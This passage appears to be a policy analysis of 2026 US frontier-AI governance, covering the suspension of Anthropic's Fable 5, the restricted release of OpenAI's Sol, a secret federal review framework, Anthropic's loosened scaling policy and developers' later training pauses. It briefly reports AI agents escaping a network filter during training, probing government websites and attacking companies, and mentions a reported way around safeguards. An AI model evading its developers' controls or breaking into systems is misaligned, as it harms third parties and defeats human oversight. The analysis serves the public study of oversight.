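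OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. The arrangement was voluntary if OpenAI only told officials who the partners were, but if officials could reject a customer, it was much closer to the licensing that the June order did not authorise.

Nobody could have predicted the delay from OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because in tests on two web browsers it found flaws but did not turn them into a complete attack. However, OpenAI also said it released the model in phases partly because it was uncertain about Sol's abilities, so some of the 13-day delay might have happened even without a request from the government.

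OpenAI called the arrangement the best route to a wider release but said it should not become the long-term default. OpenAI was not obliged to agree, but refusing would have been a considerable risk because the government had forced a rival to withdraw its models two weeks earlier.

### What the restrictions cost and changed

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export controls, three days after release | Export controls, three days after release | Request to limit the first release |
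| Length of restriction | 18 days, with access back on 1 July | 14 days for over 100 American organisations; unclear for others | 13 days |
| Who went without | All customers | All approved organisations at first | Everyone except about 20 partners |
| New safeguard | Filter against the reported technique | Unclear | Unclear |

The financial cost is unknown. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been out for only three days, so that is probably the number who could have used it. Those customers still had Anthropic's older models. The new filter continues to affect them by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same tasks, the filter did little to hinder attackers and made some defensive work harder. The inconvenience was probably justified if officials were right to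 fear a wider gap between Fable 5 and other models.

The changes to testing are harder to attribute to the events of June. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. It also set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of ways around its safeguards, and a scheme for outsiders to submit them. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its next major model, Astra, for federal review. However, CSIS notes that CAISI already had agreements with five developers to test models before release, so the events of June may have deepened this testing but did not start it.

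One argument against the intervention is that it punished a company for cooperating. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American and British governments and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, but this did not prevent the intervention. The next developer might reasonably show officials less, and a researcher who finds a flaw might hesitate to report it if the report could shut down a product that hospitals and banks use.

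Anthropic instead promised to share more. That is some evidence against the fear, but the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed the government's goodwill. Short and Toffel found that American factories were less likely to follow through on commitments they had made under an explicit threat. A better test would be whether Anthropic still reports weaknesses quickly a year later, when none of its products are suspended.

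The argument for unpublished review is speed. The government used existing powers to stop a frontier model within hours, and less than three weeks later the model had a new safety filter. In California, SB 53 took almost three months to go from the first public text of its main duties to a signature. But Anthropic might have built the filter as quickly if Amazon had simply sent it the report. The episode therefore shows that a government and a developer can both act fast, but not that the suspension was necessary.

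Anthropic's poor relations with the administration also make its case hard to generalise from. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If so, the company may have had more warning than the letter suggests. A developer on better terms with the White House might have settled the same problem by telephone, in which case developers would have to predict politics as well.

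### Whether the government would act, and by what standard

In the spring, developers mainly had to guess whether the government would intervene. The White House considered mandatory testing, dropped it, and signed a voluntary order in quick succession. By the end of June, developers knew the government was willing to intervene but not what it would object to.

In the earlier investment example, these two uncertainties are r, the chance that the government demands a safeguard, and q, the chance that the developer has the right one. Heron's developer builds early only if r times q is above 0.6. Suppose the events of June raised r from 0.3 to 0.9 and left q at 0.5. The product would rise from 0.15 to 0.45, and the developer would still wait because that is below 0.6.

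If being caught without the right safeguard also takes Heron off the market, the threshold falls to 0.4, as before, and the developer builds a safeguard. The threat of sudden suspension can therefore lead a developer to take precautions even when nobody has published a standard, at least with these invented figures.

That result holds only if the precautions make a suspension less likely. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the launch, and Fable 5 was suspended anyway. If other developers conclude that good safeguards do not help them avoid suspension, q is close to zero for them, and they would do better to spend the money on checking customers' nationality or lobbying.

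A clearer standard would raise q. Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when a way around a model's safeguards should prompt them to act. It asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft would score each technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same tasks. A government might therefore accept the scale but want someone other than the developer to apply it.

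### The framework that outsiders could not read

The voluntary framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, and reports that it was unclear whether the text was final. According to Semafor, even the largest developers had not seen the details before that meeting.

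CBS reported on 10 September that the framework was still confidential, and no published version was known by early December. The June order made the tests classified but did not require the government to keep the framework confidential. Companies do not have to reveal whether they took part in a review, and neither they nor the government has to release the results.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment, and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies conduct the review.

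If the leak is accurate, publishing the text would help less than its critics hope, because a company could read it and still not know whether Heron was "state-of-the-art". The June order lets a company inside the process ask the government about a particular model, and its staff also learn from each review what worries the officials. A developer that has never met the officials must guess or volunteer for a review whose terms it has not seen.

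*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) mainly objects that secrecy favors established developers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition ranging from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, likewise warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The reported framework does not cover open models, so their developers may face no review, but they would need to read the text before relying on that.

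The exclusion also weakens safety. The government could suspend Fable 5 because Anthropic controls access to it. If Heron's developer put the weights online, only a review before release would make a difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps that could open if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

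### Secret and published thresholds

The government has legitimate reasons to keep a threshold secret. If it announced that it would review any model that solved 60 of 100 hacking problems, Heron's developer could train the model to score 59 without making it much less dangerous. Published test problems could end up in training data, which would make the scores meaningless. Hostile governments would also learn from the published problems which attacks American officials fear most.

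These reasons mostly support hiding the test problems. The government could announce that it will review any model that can break into a well-defended hospital network without expert help, and list the safeguards such a model needs, while keeping its practice networks secret. A developer would then know what to build but could not rehearse the test. In the investment example, this would raise q without making the threshold much easier to game.

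A secret threshold also becomes clearer to some developers than to others. Altman described the review of Sol as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. After a few such reviews, a large developer will have a fair idea of what passes, while small developers and the public will not. The threshold may eventually be hardest to foresee for the companies with the fewest resources to prepare.

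Outsiders also cannot check whether the government treats companies alike. It restricted Fable 5 after release and Sol before release, which might reflect different evidence, better planning the second time, or different relations with the two companies. Equal treatment matters for the kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh modelled. If Heron's developer delays a release to satisfy officials, it will want to know that they would also delay a competitor's equally capable model.

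The agencies involved can choose to publish guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, released in autumn 2026, for dealing with AI agents that evade their controls during training or testing. The practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming containment before agents resume work. The NSA, whose director decides which models the secret threshold covers, helped write them. A developer can follow these practices without learning anything about the classified tests.

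### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it suggests only that it may make sense to turn these steps into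 law over time.

Unlike the August framework, the Accord is public, and it covers biology as well as hacking. But it gives developers very little to plan around. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. None of its four layers includes a capability threshold or a test result that would stop a release. If an auditor found that Heron's filter against pathogen questions did not work, the company would be expected to fix it but could keep selling Heron in the meantime.

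The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards that could eventually fill some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Smaller developers may also have little say in what the six decide.

When they met officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees are to aim to meet by then too. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against, and each company's standards may differ.

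These deadlines make the signatories' next two months more predictable, but Heron's developer cannot learn from them what would lead the Commerce Department to send it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

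## Why Anthropic loosened its commitments and why developers later paused

On 24 February 2026, almost four months before the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training and releasing models whenever its safeguards fell short. It said that a pause would do little good if its rivals carried on, and that a government was unlikely to stop them. If that explanation is right, the lack of a common rule weakened the industry's best-known voluntary promise. However, Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, even though there was still no such rule.

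### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the most recent to contain the company's old promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger protection than the company had, Anthropic could first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

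Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations to the industry. Anthropic then amended the policy four times, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
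|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Withhold or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
| Security against theft by states | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry | Recommended to the whole industry |
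| AI research threshold | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused |
| Main public reports | Summaries of test results and safeguards when it deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | The same, with a public notice of what kinds of material it has removed |

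The change is largest for security. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights on five levels. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research centre GovAI, explain that the fourth level, which would protect against theft by states, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic keeps its existing protections, which are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other thieves, but not a state that singles the company out.

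Anthropic also dropped a requirement attached to the lower of its two research thresholds. Once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk that the model might pursue its own goals. Version 3.0 recommends that the industry make a similar argument once models reach a higher level of ability.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. In its Risk Reports, which cover some models that it uses only internally, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it defends a risky decision partly on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous too, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing directors, must approve such a report. Outside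 review is required only if a model has reached the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important material from the public version of the report.

The Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, rather than as hard commitments. In April Anthropic reported meeting two of them. It had launched research projects on unconventional ways to protect its models and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. A company can do both without making its weights any harder to steal, so meeting these goals is little evidence of whether the Roadmap will work.

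Suppose an AI model called Heron could fit two years of AI progress into one, and a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Heron's developer would have had to hold it back until its security was good enough. Under version 3.0, the developer could usually keep training and selling Heron as long as it admitted the danger in a published report.

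### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) says that having to meet the standard in its old policy led it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. It put the third level of safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, but expected the next levels to be harder to reach. According to RAND, no company can currently reach the highest level of security, and doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

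Anthropic's main argument is that it faces a collective action problem. If it stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Another of its reasons, unrelated to rivals, was that test results were less clear than it had expected. Anthropic had hoped to use the moment when a model clearly crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, its models soon passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A large trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

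Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the original idea, added an argument about incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the necessary security by then without halting development, perhaps for years. Employees who had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore knew that a "yes" could stop the business. If Heron's results were borderline, its developer's staff would have a strong incentive to find that it fell just short of the threshold.

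This last argument is persuasive, and it applies to laws as well. If every country banned models above a certain threshold until their developers had state-proof security, Heron's developer would no longer fear losing ground to rivals, but it would still have a strong reason to test Heron gently. A common rule would solve that problem only if someone other than the developer made the judgment. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence.

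Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", but he did not present this as news or as the main cause of the revision. He put the old policy's design flaws first, while the published policy puts the collective action problem first. The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different effects for a common rule. If rivals were the main problem, a rule that bound them all might have preserved the promise. If the main problem was that nobody could meet the security standard in time, the same rule would have required governments willing to stop the whole industry.

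Anthropic also faced little regulatory uncertainty in the ordinary sense, because it was fairly confident that no government would soon require what its old policy required. As in the earlier investment example, this confidence made an expensive safeguard look pointless.

Some common rules existed by February 2026. California's law was in force, and signatories of the EU Code had agreed to proceed with a model only if they judged its systemic risks acceptable. Critics asked why this was not the kind of regulation that Anthropic said was missing. The best answer is that developers judge the risks themselves and neither text requires a particular level of security. Meta had also refused to sign the Code. Rules about writing frameworks were therefore not enough to make Anthropic keep its promise. It remains unclear whether a common rule about the safeguards themselves would have been enough.

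All of this rests on one company's account of its own motives. Other developers loosened their promises over the same period, but they may have done so either because there was no common rule or because they simply wanted to sell better models sooner.

### Whether the escape clause had already emptied the promise

The old policy always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it back to the first version, in 2023, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version made the exception much wider. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the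 overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

One could conclude from this that Anthropic only moved a footnote into the main text. The table tests that idea using a model that has reached the highest AI research threshold while its developer's security is still too weak to stop an attack by a state.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
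|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Hold the model back | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All that have one, or soon will, have strong safeguards | Hold the model back | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| At least one lacks equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | May lower its safeguards | May go ahead |
| It cannot tell how good their safeguards are | Hold the model back | May go ahead |

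The new version differs almost completely from the old one when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, but very little when a rival is visibly reckless, because one such rival was enough to release Anthropic from its promise under either version. Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting position. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if others were careless, but now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

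Anthropic will most likely not know whether one of the scenarios applies, and it says it will often "not have enough information" to tell. Karnofsky gives this as a reason against a stronger commitment, because a promise to pause even without proof that rivals were behaving well could force a very costly pause that nobody thought wise. A rule that made developers reveal their safeguards to one another, or to a common inspector, would make the remaining promises more useful, because Anthropic could more often tell when it was in a situation where it has promised to wait. This is probably the best argument for common disclosure rules to come out of the episode, and it does not depend on any government agreeing to halt development.

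Many people nonetheless regarded the revision as a broken promise. One critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had urged him to hold the company to account. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the "if-then" structure that made the policy worth having. They also argued that Anthropic could have said plainly if the promise had always depended on rivals.

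Karnofsky replied that he had never counted on a voluntary pause. He had wanted these policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He had discussed escape clauses publicly, and he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. But he wished the first policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

That defends Karnofsky better than it defends Anthropic. The company described version 2.2 on the policy's first page as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the exception in footnote 17. Readers who believed the first page were not careless. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and did not correct them.

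They still mildly favour the revision overall. They first disliked it, mainly because they think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would have faced scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while one that admits a high risk in a report and defends going ahead will attract much less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think it could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped the promise and explained why. They would rather the company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it would not keep.

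Some of Williams and Freund's own criticisms suggest that Anthropic had more options than these three courses. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of ability. Neither depends on what rivals do. Williams and Freund also point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it broke the modest promises that remain. A promise to pause only if its existing protections lapsed would have been easy to keep, and would have given outsiders a firm commitment to rely on.

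They add that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic was in early 2026. They also feared that other developers would copy the loosening but not the new reports. If Heron's developer did so, it could cite Anthropic's argument about rivals while contributing to the problem Anthropic described.

### Fixing rules for a practice that keeps changing

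In 2024, as safety frameworks were spreading, Karnofsky argued that practices for managing AI risk were immature and would need frequent revision. If he is right, rules that a legislature locks in early will be predictable but wrong.

The change log in the July version of Anthropic's policy is good evidence for this. In 2023 the company treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require them. It also started out testing its models every three months, but found that this led staff to test often instead of thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months. If California had copied the 2023 policy into law, every large developer would have had to follow a timetable that Anthropic itself had found harmful.

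The AI research threshold has been harder still to define. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and revised it in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Part of the current test is whether AI progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. For example, if more computing power and better methods each used to improve models threefold a year, the combined improvement was ninefold, and doubled progress would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. Anthropic would not count a year in which AI greatly sped up research but something else slowed it by as much, because the overall pace would not have risen.

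In the autumn of 2026, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This resembles Anthropic's threshold, but an inspector could not tell from METR's figure whether the company had crossed it. METR compared progress on one kind of task with the year before, while Anthropic's test concerns overall ability and uses as its baseline the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much.

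The freedom to revise commitments also has a drawback. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's requirements so that it no longer had to protect its model weights against employees with access to the systems that handle them. The company said that a terrorist would be more likely to trick a released model into helping than to obtain stolen weights, and that only a few employees could steal them. This reasoning may well be sound, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether Anthropic had learned something about the threat or had found the old standard too hard to meet in time.

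Legislators can avoid some of this conflict by setting in advance the parts of a rule that do not depend on the state of the science, such as how often Heron's developer must report, who sees the full report, and who may overrule its conclusion. They can also require notice before a developer changes its framework. California lets a developer publish a weaker framework up to 30 days after changing it. If the developer had to give 30 days' notice beforehand, it could revise its tests just as often, but regulators and rivals would have time to object or adapt.

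A law could also specify the result and leave the method open. Anthropic now takes this approach in its recommendations, where it asks for a strong argument that, for example, a small team could not use a model or its stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Such a law would not go out of date when a better filter became available. But it would be less predictable than a list of required controls, because Heron's developer would know what it had to show but not which arguments an examiner would accept. That uncertainty should shrink if the examiner publishes its decisions, much as later makers of a medical device can learn from what the FDA has accepted. The first developer whose model reached a new ability would still have few relevant decisions to learn from.

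### The pauses of August and September

Developers began to show restraint later in 2026, after accidents involving their models. Besides the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a break-in by a Meta model, which Meta attributed to a mistake in setting up a test, and attacks on three companies by Google's Gemini. Google reported the Gemini attacks in September, four months after they happened and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them.

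In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and OpenAI was using it to prepare models for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month Anthropic announced measures to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developer intends. Anthropic had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused the riskier environments in which its models practise.

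OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

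Late that month it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU.

Incidents are the most convincing explanation for these decisions. The incidents preceded the decisions, the companies cited them or the problems they revealed, and the measures fitted those problems. A developer whose agents escape during training has a practical reason to stop that training, even if it cares only about its own legal costs, because each escape can injure a stranger who may sue. The attorney general of California and the European Commission were already questioning OpenAI.

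The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from the effect of public pressure, because the public learned of most of the incidents within weeks. The halted release is some evidence that publicity was not the only cause, because OpenAI's researchers raised the objections before customers had the model. But OpenAI also had reason to think that another public accident so soon after the first ones would harm it more than a delayed release.

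These pauses also differ from the promise Anthropic had withdrawn, which was meant to stop development before a dangerous model hurt anyone. Most of the pauses in August and September came after models had already misbehaved outside their tests. Waiting until then worked tolerably well for break-ins that companies could clean up, but it would be a poor way to find out that Heron can help make a pathogen.

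### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. He denied that any incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

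Amodei (2026) had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. One of his two reasons was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger depends on how companies build AI, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He still considered a full halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, so he would probably not call what Anthropic was doing a "pause".

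Anthropic's policy did not oblige it to wait. The company has promised to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hardly a clear lead, and he did not claim that his rivals were safe. The delay fits best under Anthropic's April addition to the policy, that it would consider pausing in other cases too. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe such a policy would make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own. He was not necessarily wrong, since six weeks may not be significant and the policy does not seem to have caused the delay. But the delay weakens the argument that a developer cannot slow down until its rivals must do the same.

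How much it weakens that argument depends on how much progress Anthropic loses. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. The delay is much smaller relative to Anthropic's own progress. If METR's estimate held for all of Anthropic's work for a year, and the company never made up the lost time, it would progress about 1.8 times as fast as the year before instead of twice as fast. This probably overstates the loss, because its staff can keep improving existing models during the delay.

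Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much, but one day's movement in a newly listed share is weak evidence, and they may have been reacting to other news. They may also have thought that a careful company was less likely to lose a product overnight, as Anthropic had in June. A reputation for safety also helps Anthropic recruit researchers and win cautious customers, so not all of its commercial incentives favour speed.

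Regulation may also have played a part. By late November a federal bill was under revision and the European Commission was considering formal proceedings against Anthropic. But no known rule, existing or proposed, required a six-week wait before pretraining. If Anthropic was responding to expected regulation, it was more likely trying to influence lawmakers than to comply early. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also called for new laws, and a company can more easily ask Congress to slow all developers if it has already slowed its own work.

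Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices, but writes that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. He thinks Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate. His description of the company's record seems fair for 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause because rivals would not stop, but in November it waited even though they still had not promised to.

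Rivals cannot easily plan around a voluntary delay. They did not know in October that Anthropic's was coming, and they cannot know how long it will last. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Unless Anthropic publishes the standard it is trying to reach, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it resumed training because its safeguards were ready or because a competitor was catching up.

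## What developers say they want from regulators

Amodei announced Anthropic's November delay in an essay that also asked Congress to slow every frontier developer. Companies had been making similar requests since June 2026, often saying they wanted clearer or more uniform rules. These statements are good evidence of what would suit the companies but weaker evidence that predictable rules would make AI safer, because a developer may ask for a mild federal law to head off a stricter one, or for duties that its rivals would find harder to meet. Even a sincere request can mislead about safety, since Heron's developer in the earlier investment example could save money by learning the rules early even when the public ended up less safe.

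A company's request is more convincing if granting it would burden the company, or if the company's lobbyists ask for the same thing in private. OpenAI and Anthropic made five detailed proposals between June and November: OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices, and essays that leaders of both companies published on 30 November. The table leaves out OpenAI's essay, which does not explain what governments would do.

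| Proposal | Who would check models | Could the government block a model? | State laws on the same risks | Uncertainty it would mainly reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI and outside auditors | No | Overridden | Whether states will add rules |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Independent evaluators | Yes, under one of several designs | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | How officials will treat a given model |
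| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | Only through a federal court | Largely overridden | Whether officials can stop a model suddenly |
| Amodei's essay (November) | Government or licensed evaluators, and others working inside the company | Yes | Kept, and free to be stricter | Whether rivals will slow down too |

### The two plans of June 2026

OpenAI wanted Congress to base a federal law on the three state laws and then override state rules on the same risks. It wrote that this would combine "strong safeguards with regulatory certainty" (reproduced in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology). Under the proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release once it had enough staff. It could recommend changes but not stop a release, and if it missed its legal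 deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI did not propose a number of days. If Congress chose 60 and Heron's developer handed the model over on 1 March, the developer would know that it could release Heron by 30 April whatever CAISI found. Such a deadline would be very predictable, but it would not keep a dangerous model off the market. Khan points out that the evaluation would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension when an evaluation runs late. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and could face liability for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a later lawsuit cannot undo.

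Developers might also be left for a time with neither the old state rules nor a working version of the new federal ones. Congress can override state laws as soon as it passes a bill, but there is still no agreed way to measure some of the dangers that CAISI would test for, such as loss of control. Khan adds that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", on which several of its duties depend. Definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

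Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. These developers would test their models for risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted results and publish its own opinion of them. Developers would also have to report any theft of model weights, which the state laws require only if someone is hurt.

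Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the plan to aviation rules, which let a government agency ground unsafe planes. But Anthropic offered legislators several designs for that power, some much weaker than others. In one, the agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that Heron posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the danger. Another safeguard would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

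Those limits would help a developer predict how officials would treat its model and whether they would treat its rivals the same way. Anthropic published them two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, so its concern about arbitrary treatment predated the letter. It already had a reason for concern because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

Both plans are mainly for the United States, and a developer couldn't use either to learn what China will require. OpenAI did ask for audit standards that would work across jurisdictions, which could let Heron's developer use one audit in several of them. That month, the company's leaders also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want*".

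### When a court could block Heron

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Much of the criticism since then has been about the bill's conditions for blocking a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises those conditions.

If an outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds that any determined user can get past Heron's pathogen filter, and considers the danger imminent, it must tell the department within 72 hours. Heron's developer pays the evaluator's fee, which cannot depend on the result. To suspend Heron, the department needs an order from a federal judge in Washington. It must show the judge a foreseeable and imminent risk that Heron will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

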